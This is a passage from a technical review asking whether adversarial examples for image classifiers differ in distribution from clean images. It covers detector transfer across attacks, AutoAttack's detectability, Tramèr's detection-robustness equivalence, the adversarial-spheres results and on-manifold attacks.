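The round trip cannot increase the TV between the clean and adversarial distributions, for the same reason that features cannot, although the paper's diagram of the method shows them overlapping much less afterward. The round trip can only make an existing difference easier or harder to learn. Accuracy on PGD at 1/255 was 93% with 1,000 denoising steps but 53% with 250, hardly better than guessing.

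The detector also did badly on attacks that were absent from its training data. If it had learned to recognise distance from the manifold, it should also have detected new attacks that left the manifold. A version trained to identify the attack was often right, though it confused similar methods, such as PGD with AutoAttack and DeepFool with C&W. This is what one would expect if the network had learned the traces of particular attacks.

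### What an approximate model can show

Some conclusions don't depend on the model being accurate. The condition "BPD above 4.5" defines a region of image space even if the PixelCNN's probabilities are wrong, and the model's errors affect only how useful that region is. Song and colleagues found that 1.75% of clean test images fall in it. Natural images are therefore uncommon in the region as a whole, and an adversarial image found there supports the single-image claim to that extent.

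The same count limits the conclusion, because at 1.75%, natural images are uncommon in the region but not absent. They may include photographs of gravel or foliage, where each pixel is hard to predict from its neighbours. The region is also vast, so even if we know an adversarial image is inside it, we don't know whether many such photographs are nearby or none.

A high model probability is much weaker evidence. Training raises the probability of the training images but lowers it elsewhere only indirectly, because the total has to be 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a model can give images of house numbers a density 10^994 times too high and still almost never generate one. An adversarial image that gets an ordinary or high probability, as some DeepFool and C&W images did, could therefore lie among natural images or far from them.

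The PixelCNN results support the single-image claim for FGSM and BIM at 8/255 only in the narrow sense that the pixels are less predictable than in nearly all clean photographs. Harmless noise of the same size has the same effect. Attacks also don't seem to need this effect to succeed. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks confined to an approximate data manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

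## Does the difference belong to adversarial examples or to particular attacks?

Every attack can produce a set of images that differs in distribution from clean images, even if the sets don't all differ in the same way. Suppose one attack leaves a faint grid on its images and another leaves faint speckle. Each set differs from clean images, and a suitable detector could catch either, but the two sets may share nothing except that they fool the classifier. The phrase "adversarial examples come from a different distribution" usually suggests the stronger claim that all adversarial examples share one difference from clean images.

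### Detectors that meet a new attack

One test is to train a detector on one attack and try it on another, as Harder and colleagues did with their Fourier-domain detector. *SpectralDefense* (2021) reports that FGSM, BIM and PGD disturb an image's spectrum in a similar way, and that a detector trained on one of them works on the others. To detect DeepFool and C&W, the team had to add the spectra of activations inside the attacked network.

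FGSM, BIM and PGD are close relatives, since all of them step in the direction that raises the loss, so transfer between them says little about attacks in general. The same caution applies to *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which tested eight attacks, most of them variants of FGSM. A detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.80% accuracy on the other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, which the paper likens to a physical perturbation, it reached a macro-F1 of only 84.39%. (The F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), and macro-F1 averages the scores for adversarial and clean images.)

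Some detectors transfer better to attacks they weren't trained on. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector trained on FGSM and PGD images was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four other attacks, including C&W and Square Attack. Two rival detectors scored between 45% and 60% on the same attacks, roughly what guessing would achieve. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also report that their detector, trained only on PGD, still performed well on the other four attacks they tested.

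When a detector does worse on a new attack, the reason may be its threshold. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from the image alone, mostly about its frequencies, edges and textures, and passes them to a small classifier. A version trained on PGD images was 91.60% accurate on C&W images, compared with 99.70% for a version trained on C&W. The PGD-trained version still had an AUROC of 0.998 on C&W, which means it ranked almost every adversarial image above almost every clean one, but its threshold was suited to PGD. Two older detectors in the same comparison, which rely on the attacked network, lost more accuracy. They averaged 83% to 86% on unfamiliar attacks, and their AUROC fell too, so a better threshold would not have fixed this.

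*Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a detector trained on strong FGSM images missed weak PGD images at the usual threshold of 0.5 but would have been over 99% accurate at 0.001. A defender can partly avoid this problem by using clean images to set the threshold, which doesn't require knowing the attack.

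### Why AutoAttack images are easy to detect

Much research on robustness relies on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers. Its best-known test runs AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued that this attack is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector catches it. They trained the Fourier detector separately for each of six attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the version of the detector that uses only the image. The false-positive rate can be calculated from their published F1 scores and miss rates if half the test images were clean.

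| Attack | Attack success | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | TV is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 100% | 4.7% | 0.95 |
| BIM | 99.4% | 100% | 9.3% | 0.91 |
| PGD | 99.3% | 100% | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | 0.92 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 46.7% | 42.0% | 0.05 |
| C&W | 100% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 0.01 |

The detector's results in the last two rows can't be distinguished from chance with a test set of about 300 images of each kind. DeepFool and C&W fooled the classifier every time, and this detector could not learn to detect their images even though it was trained on them.

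AutoAttack is easy to detect because nearly all of its images on an undefended classifier come from PGD. Its standard mode runs four attacks in turn, starting with a version of PGD, and each later attack runs only on the images on which the previous one failed. PGD alone succeeds about 99% of the time. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) ran the four attacks separately at 8/255 in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. The image-based detector had an F1 score of 94% on the first version of PGD and 91% on the second, but 64% on Square Attack and 60% on FAB, both below the 67% it would have scored by flagging every image.

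FAB, DeepFool and C&W all look for a small change just large enough to alter the label, while PGD keeps raising the loss within the perturbation limit it is given. The detector therefore seems to respond to how a particular method uses the perturbation it is allowed, and an image can fool the classifier without showing that pattern.

Lorenz and colleagues ranked attacks by the share of all images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, a measure that doesn't include false alarms. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, only 10.33% of C&W images escaped, but the F1 score implies that the detector flagged 269 of 300 clean images as well as 269 of 300 adversarial ones, so it hadn't separated them at all.

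They also found that the gradient-based attacks became easier to detect at higher resolutions. For AutoAttack on ImageNet, the image-based detector missed 11% of adversarial images at 32 pixels a side and under 1% at 128. It also flagged at least a third of the clean images at each size, so the implied bound on TV rose only from 0.55 to 0.66.

### What happens as the budget shrinks

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack experiment with smaller budgets. These are their results for ImageNet, with the bounds on TV worked out in the same way:

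| Budget (ε) | Attack success | TV bound, image only | TV bound, network's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 2/255 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1/255 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5/255 | 96.9% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

On ImageNet, detection from the image alone almost completely fails at 2/255, while the attack still succeeds every time. On CIFAR-10, the attack weakened along with detection, succeeding on only 12.3% of images at 0.5/255. The ImageNet result is more informative because it shows that an attack can still cause misclassification when the detector finds almost no trace of it in the image.

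A smaller ε removes the part of the difference that these detectors can find, but this doesn't show that the two distributions converge. The classifier was about 78% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, so an attack that succeeds 96.9% of the time raises its error by about 75 percentage points. By the bound in the section on detector accuracy, TV must then be at least 0.75, though a detector might need the correct labels to exploit the difference.

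Tests on whole batches can still do well at moderate budgets. The *USAD* test, for example, has nearly perfect power at 4/255 with batches of only 10 images. But even if a test detects both PGD and C&W batches, they may differ from clean images in different ways, because a two-sample test can respond to a different feature each time.

### Traces of the file rather than the attack

Saving a picture as an ordinary image file rounds away any change of less than half a brightness level, so budgets below 0.5/255 are not realistic, as Lorenz and colleagues point out. If an experimenter skips the rounding, the adversarial images keep fractional pixel values that distinguish them from clean images.

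File formats can cause the same trouble. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If an experimenter takes clean photographs from JPEG files but resizes the attacked copies and saves them without compression, a detector could learn to recognise compression. It would then work on every attack, because all the attacked images went through the same software. So good transfer between attacks is not enough to show that the attacks themselves produce a common difference. A useful control is to run clean images through the attack program with a perturbation budget of zero, save them in the same way as the attacked ones, and count how many the detector flags.

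The classifiers in *FeatureLens* detected C&W images with 98% to 99.7% accuracy from image statistics, while the image-based Fourier detector did no better than chance on C&W. Larger perturbations or a richer set of features might explain the gap, but so might a difference in processing. The zero-budget control would help distinguish these explanations.

### A separate distribution for each type of perturbation

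Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, proposed the multi-domain hypothesis that clean images and each type of adversarial perturbation form separate domains, so there is no single adversarial distribution even for one classifier. They considered three types, which limit the largest change to any pixel value (L∞), the Euclidean distance from the clean image (L2) or the sum of the sizes of all the changes (L1). One of their motives was that training a classifier to resist one type often fails to protect it against the others.

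Their main evidence comes from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel of values inside a network:

output = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + a small constant) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, which the network records during training, and γ and β are parameters it learns. Liu and colleagues gave a network four sets of means and variances, one for clean images and one for each type of perturbation. These sets clearly differed in an early layer. They also proved that, for a linear classifier, the Wasserstein distance between any two of the domains is greater than zero.

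The proof establishes very little, because any two attacks that push in different directions would produce different distributions. Suppose a linear classifier for the two-pixel camera adds 3 times the first pixel to 4 times the second, and an attacker wants to lower the total. With a budget of 0.1, the best L∞ attack darkens both pixels by 0.1, the best L2 attack darkens them by 0.06 and 0.08, and the best L1 attack darkens only the second pixel, by 0.1. Each attack moves the whole class by a fixed amount in its own direction, so the resulting distributions can't be identical.

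*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) weakens the evidence from batch normalisation. Using a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, it measured how far adversarial perturbations and random noise of the same magnitude shift the recorded statistics. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size, although the adversarial images reduced accuracy far more than the noisy ones. In networks with separate clean and adversarial branches, the recorded statistics differed much less between branches than the learned γ and β did. Some of the contrast that Liu and colleagues observed may therefore come from how the branches were trained.

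Two sets of images can have the same means and variances and still differ in other ways. Adversarial examples could also come from several distributions and share a feature, just as photographs of cats and photographs of dogs follow different distributions but both show fur. The results on DeepFool and C&W fit several distributions better than one, but they don't rule out something common to all of them.

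### What a universal detector would imply

If all adversarial examples within a given perturbation budget differed from clean images in the same way, a detector that recognised this difference would catch every attack within that budget. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that such a detector would be a much bigger advance than its makers usually claim.

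He treats a detector as a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. From such a detector, he builds a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Take an image z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x, and run the detector on it.
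2. If the detector gives a label, return that label. It is correct, because z lies within ε of x.
3. If the detector refuses, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts. At least one exists, since x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it.
4. Return the label of whichever accepted image turns up. That image is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so it lies within ε of x and its label is correct.

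Suppose an image is a single brightness value, x is 0.70 with the correct label "bright", and ε is 0.10. The detector outputs "bright" from 0.68 to 0.72 and rejects everything else between 0.60 and 0.80. An attacker moves the image to 0.65, and the detector rejects it. The search covers 0.60 to 0.70, finds accepted images only from 0.68 to 0.70, and returns "bright".

The search in step 3 is too slow for this classifier to be practical with a deep network. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

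This gives a way to check claims about detectors. From a detector's published error rates, the robust accuracy that it implies is at least

1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + the classifier's ordinary error).

Tramèr applied this to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. Five of those 12 use methods described in earlier sections:

| Method | Attack budget (ε) | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
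|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ of 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman's density and instability scores | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifiers | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The same calculation applies to the AutoAttack detector of Lorenz and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it missed no adversarial images and flagged about 3.7% of clean ones, and the classifier's own error was 6%. These figures imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best one Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data reached about 79%. The implied accuracy is so high because the detector's figures hold for AutoAttack and not for every change within 8/255. The detector missed most FAB images at the same budget. Tramèr says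 the same of most of the 14 detectors, whose makers saw them catch some fixed attacks and concluded that they would catch all attacks.

The comparison figures date from 2022 or earlier, so a detector from 2026 should be compared with newer ones. But some results would deserve suspicion however good classifiers become. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that benchmark attacks make about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid, meaning that people no longer clearly see the original object. A classifier that agrees with people therefore can't score much above 90% at the benchmark's budget of 8/255. If a detector were reported to score much above 90% at the larger budget of 16/255, that would imply a classifier that gives the original label even where people no longer would.

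A common difference may still exist. Small perturbations rarely fool people, so robust classification is presumably possible, and by the converse of Tramèr's result, a robust classifier could in principle be turned into a universal detector. But a detector that found such a difference would also bring a breakthrough in robust classification, and none of the detectors he examined had shown one.

### Differences that an attacker can remove

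Adversarial examples designed to evade a particular detector have often lacked the difference it relied on, and Tramèr notes that many of the detectors he surveyed failed this way. If an image within the same perturbation budget still fools the classifier but lacks that difference, then the difference isn't essential to being adversarial, even if every image from an ordinary attack has it.

The inference covers one property at a time. An attack that nearly always succeeds against an accurate classifier must still produce a high TV between clean and adversarial images, so if it removes one difference, others remain or appear. The set-level claim can therefore also hold for the new images, but because of a different feature.

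Gao and colleagues reply that their two-sample test kept its power when they tried to defeat it themselves. Ordinary adversarial images fooled their ResNet-18 100% of the time. They also made two sets of images with the test in mind, which fooled the classifier 89.08% and 61.34% of the time, and the test still flagged both sets. They conclude that an attacker who evades the test also loses some ability to fool the classifier. If attackers could not avoid that loss, the difference would be tied more closely to the misclassification than a spectral trace is. *USAD* likewise reports that its test withstood an attack designed against it.

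These trials are encouraging but narrow. Each team tested its own method, and a different attack might succeed where theirs failed. Several of the detectors that Tramèr surveyed had also passed their makers' own trials. Gao and colleagues' test retunes its kernel on part of the incoming data, but they attacked a simplified version with fixed settings. They argue that retuning protects the test because an attacker has no fixed target. That may be right, but retuning also means the test can use a different feature each time. Its success therefore supports the set-level claim without identifying any one feature that all adversarial examples share.

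## Can adversarial examples lie within the distribution of natural images?

Many attacks leave traces in their images, but that doesn't mean an image has to fall outside the natural distribution to fool a classifier. This is hard to test with photographs because nobody knows their true distribution. Some researchers have therefore invented tasks whose distribution they know exactly and looked for classifier errors within it.

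### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two hollow spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point serves as an "image" and has 500 coordinates. Half the points are spread evenly over each sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so it stayed inside the data distribution and its correct label couldn't change. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error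 the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The single-image claim is false for these errors. Rotating a sphere can move any point on it to any other without changing the distribution, so all points are equally typical.

As a set, successful adversarial points still have a different distribution from clean points, because they are selected for being misclassified. The network misclassifies fewer than one clean point in 10 million, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is nearly 1.

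A simpler network shows how such errors can escape 20 million random tests. After rotating the input, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although well over half of its α values were outside that range.

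Suppose the α values average 0.8 but one of them is 1.2. The squared coordinates of a random point on the inner sphere add up to 1 and are spread over all 500 axes, so its total is close to 0.8 and the network classifies it correctly. A point on the axis whose α is 1.2 gets a total of 1.2, and the network wrongly places it on the outer sphere. Random sampling practically never produces such a point, but an attacker can move towards one.

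These errors can be avoided. The same network got all 500 values right when trained on the full 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for a pair of spheres.

### Why a rare error is a nearby error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres, any classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points. The proof depends on where most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies. Measured along any direction, the height of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator perpendicular to that direction.

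Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from the other points is a single cap around one pole. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 0.104. An average point is therefore about 0.1 away from an error, and any other arrangement would bring the errors closer. In general, the average distance is at most about

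Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs. The measured distances were close to the limit, so the networks' errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed. They concluded that a network can become more robust on this task only by making fewer errors. They also argued that adversarial examples have no characteristic that would reveal tampering.

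Unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions, MNIST digits vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry requires. So the sphere example proves that adversarial examples can exist inside a distribution, but the theorem doesn't explain why errors lie so close to real digits.

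In a variation on the task, *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) moves every point straight to the other sphere. If both spheres are equally common, the moved points have the same distribution as the original ones, so TV is 0. But the move also changes the correct labels, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the rule that errors can't rise by more than TV doesn't apply.

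### Images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended this kind of argument to data that look more like pictures. They assumed that a smooth generator produces each image from a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers. In the simplest case, "smooth" means that changing z by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

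For each image, they considered the nearest generated image to which the classifier gives a different label. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images that have such a neighbour within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, at least 83% of images have a differently labelled neighbour within a distance of η, and that neighbour belongs to the distribution. For example, if z has 100 numbers, L is 1 and images have a typical length of 10, that distance is 2.

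The new label may be correct, though. Any classifier has to change its label somewhere between two classes, so the bound applies even to a perfect classifier, and it would apply to people too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) relaxes the smoothness assumption, so its bounds also cover class-conditional generators.

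Fawzi and colleagues then trained a generator on CIFAR-10, with 100 numbers in z, and measured how far they had to move its images before a classifier changed its label. They did this once with the altered image restricted to the generator's outputs and once without restriction. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images changed label, as a percentage of an image's typical length:

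| Classifier | Staying among generated images | Moving in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet trained on adversarial examples | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Small changes that stay within the generated distribution can therefore change the label, but for the two ordinary classifiers these changes were 21 and 30 times larger than changes that are allowed to leave it. On house numbers, they were about 2 to 8 times larger, depending on the network. The theoretical limit for CIFAR-10 was 10%, far above all the measured distances, so the theorem again does not explain how close the boundaries are.

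They also proved that a classifier can remove most of this gap by replacing each incoming image with the nearest generated image and labelling that one instead. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the original is still only r away, so the nearest generated image is at most r away too. The replacement is then at most 2r from the original. To change the label, the attacker must therefore move the image at least half as far as an attack inside the distribution would. This works only as well as the generator describes real images, which limits its use as a defence.

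### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are closer to clean images than we should expect from how often classifiers misclassify noisy images. They first considered a classifier with a flat decision boundary.

When we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, only the part of the noise that points towards the classifier's decision boundary can cause an error. That part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so if the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. The noise as a whole has a length of about σ·√3,072, or 55.4σ. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the photograph, while the nearest error is 0.23 away, about 24 times closer.

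Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they measured the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most images, this distance was close to the one predicted for a flat boundary. For example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. A flat boundary would be 0.246 away, and PGD found an image classified as a miniature poodle at 0.189. However, when PGD could target any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only an approximation.

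They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets at least 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at their centre. The evidence for clean photographs comes from measurements, and there is at least one exception, an MNIST network that became more robust to small perturbations after training on adversarial examples but no more robust to noise.

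The same arithmetic explains why random noise can seem harmless, as it did in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. If a flat boundary is 6σ away, random noise crosses it about once in a billion tries, too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, but an attacker can cross it with a change one-ninth as long as the noise.

Ford and colleagues showed that adversarial examples need not lie in rare pockets separate from a model's other errors. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the errors found by PGD and by random noise lay in the same connected region. But this doesn't show that adversarial examples lie within the distribution of natural images, because noisy images also differ from clean ones.

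### Searching along the manifold

A more direct approach is to attack an image while allowing only changes that keep it plausible. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) did this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* with FONTS, a dataset they generated by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they generated the images, they knew the manifold exactly. For a given letter and font, it consists of all the images that these transformations can produce.

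They first ran an ordinary PGD attack with a large pixel budget of 0.3 (about 77/255). For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest point on the manifold by adjusting the transformation until the rendered letter matched the image as well as possible. This point was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They got a similar result on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

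This shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they favor directions perpendicular to it, because almost any perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold would be nearly perpendicular. The FONTS transformations have six adjustable numbers, while the images have 784 pixels. A random perturbation would therefore have only about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along the manifold, and its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its length. Even with 50 dimensions, as on EMNIST, that distance would be about 97% of the perturbation's length.

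The second attack changed the transformation instead of the pixels. With z for the numbers that describe an image and dec(z) for the image they produce, it looked for the change ζ that solves

max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no number in z changing by more than 0.3,

where f is the classifier. The letter and font stayed fixed, so the result was always another valid image of the same letter. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to stand in for the unknown manifold.

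These on-manifold adversarial examples did exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On FONTS they were slightly transformed letters, and on the other datasets the attack made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The attack limits the change to z, so a shifted letter may differ from the original in many pixels, whereas PGD limits the change to the pixels themselves.

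To find out what causes each kind of error, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. As the training set grew, the test error and the on-manifold attack's success rate fell, but the ordinary attack's success rate barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on valid images that the network didn't see in training, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is largely separate from generalisation.

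The results of training with on-manifold adversarial examples support this conclusion. The networks became more accurate on clean FONTS images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators approximated the manifold less well.

### Boundaries that cling to the manifold

If more training data barely protects a network from ordinary attacks, something other than a shortage of clean examples must make it vulnerable. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that training itself places the decision boundary very close to the data manifold.

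They imagine the manifold as a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, with cat pictures and guacamole pictures scattered across it. They claim that the boundary becomes a second sheet lying almost against the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the two kinds of picture. This second sheet has shallow dimples, so that it passes just below each group of cats and just above each group of guacamole pictures. The network then classifies every picture on the first sheet correctly, but an attacker can change a picture's label from "cat" to "guacamole" by moving it slightly downwards. The tilted classifier for the two-pixel camera is a simple case of such a boundary.

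They described training as two phases, in which the boundary first moves quickly towards the manifold and then slowly forms the dimples. They observed both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. That fits their account, but the distance was already small before training began, so the boundary's movement towards the manifold can't fully explain why it is small.

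They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the manifold around real images. This let them split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold was small and hardly affected the network's output, but it made visual sense, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or turning the grass around an aeroplane blue to suggest a ship at sea. When they restricted PGD to one kind of direction at a time, the perpendicular attacks needed much smaller changes than the attacks along the manifold.

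Part of this contrast would be expected simply because the restricted attack has fewer directions to search. If a linear classifier is equally sensitive in every direction on average, restricting an attack to k of n dimensions makes the required perturbation about √(n/k) times longer. Fawzi and colleagues' generator had 100 dimensions and produced images with 3,072, so the predicted factor is 5.5. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers had factors of 21 and 30, so those networks seem to have been especially sensitive in directions that lead away from the generated images, unless the restricted search missed some closer label changes. The factors for the house-number classifiers were about 2 to 8, which is not clear evidence of the same sensitivity. Attacks restricted to k random directions would be a useful control for both studies.

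### Weights that training never changes

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied data that lie exactly on a flat subspace, as the two-pixel camera's photographs lie on the diagonal. They proved that ordinary training can leave a network vulnerable to perturbations perpendicular to that subspace.

Suppose a neuron starts with random weights of 0.5 for the first pixel and −0.3 for the second. Each training step adds some multiple of a training image to the weights. Both pixels are equal in every training image, so both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at 0.8 however long training lasts. If an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, the neuron's input changes by 0.08. Training can't reduce this sensitivity because the two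 pixels never differ in the training images.

For a network with m neurons in one hidden layer, on images with d pixel values, Melamed and colleagues showed that the output's slope in the perpendicular directions is very likely to be at least

√(k·ℓ/(2·m·d)),

where k is the number of neurons that are active for the image and ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the subspace. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions lie outside, the slope is at least 0.47. An image with 3,072 values of about 1 has a length of 55, but if the slope held steady, a perpendicular move of about 2 would change the output by 1.

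A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label changes further on, so they proved separately that one perpendicular direction can flip the label of any image in the subspace. This result requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits a network for CIFAR-10 images to eight hidden neurons. They describe the requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

Starting with smaller random weights reduces the problem, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, including those that the data never affect. In an experiment on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network more robust to perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Together with the results of Stutz and colleagues, this suggests that the two kinds of adversarial example have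 different causes, since more data reduces errors on the manifold while smaller unused weights reduce errors away from it.

Real photographs don't lie exactly on a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, but the remaining 5% means training still has some effect on the weights in the other directions. Whether their result holds for curved manifolds is an open problem.

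### A manifold that is only estimated

For photographs, whether an adversarial example counts as on-manifold or off-manifold depends on how the researcher estimates the manifold. Melamed and colleagues needed 98 directions for a flat approximation of CIFAR-10 that captures 90% of the variation, and 216 for one that captures 95%. A random perturbation has about 18% of its length inside the smaller approximation and 27% inside the larger one, so more of the same perturbation counts as on-manifold when the approximation includes more directions.

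Recent work still relies on rough estimates of the set of natural images. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold parts of a perturbation exploit quirks of one network and therefore fail to fool others. Its attack tries to suppress those parts by resizing images or reducing the number of brightness levels. These steps remove fine detail, which isn't the same as returning an image to the set of natural ones. The paper notes that generative models can come closer but require more computation.

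*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a set defined by the network instead of estimating the data manifold. This set, the "perceptual manifold" of a class, contains every input that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, even if the input doesn't look like a picture. The paper relates the set's dimension to the network's robustness. This relationship could help explain why networks classify so many strange inputs as "cat", but it can't be used to determine whether a particular adversarial image is a natural image.

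Where the manifold is known, adversarial examples exist both on and off it. The errors on the spheres belong to the data distribution, and FONTS has adversarial letters of both kinds. For photographs, several different estimates suggest that ordinary attacks mostly move images away from the manifold. It is less certain that on-manifold adversarial photographs exist, because an image on an estimated manifold may still be off the real one. For example, many of the adversarial faces that Stutz and colleagues produced for CelebA did not look realistic.

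## Does a difference in distribution explain why classifiers fail?

An adversarial image can lie off the data manifold and still be misclassified for another reason. In the two-pixel example, the tilted classifier mislabels one point off the diagonal but correctly labels its mirror image, which is equally far from the diagonal. The claim that classifiers fail because adversarial images lie outside the training distribution therefore needs separate evidence. If the claim is right, other shifts of the same size should reduce accuracy by a similar amount, a network trained on adversarial perturbations should learn little about clean images, and moving an adversarial image back among the natural ones should make the classifier label it correctly again.

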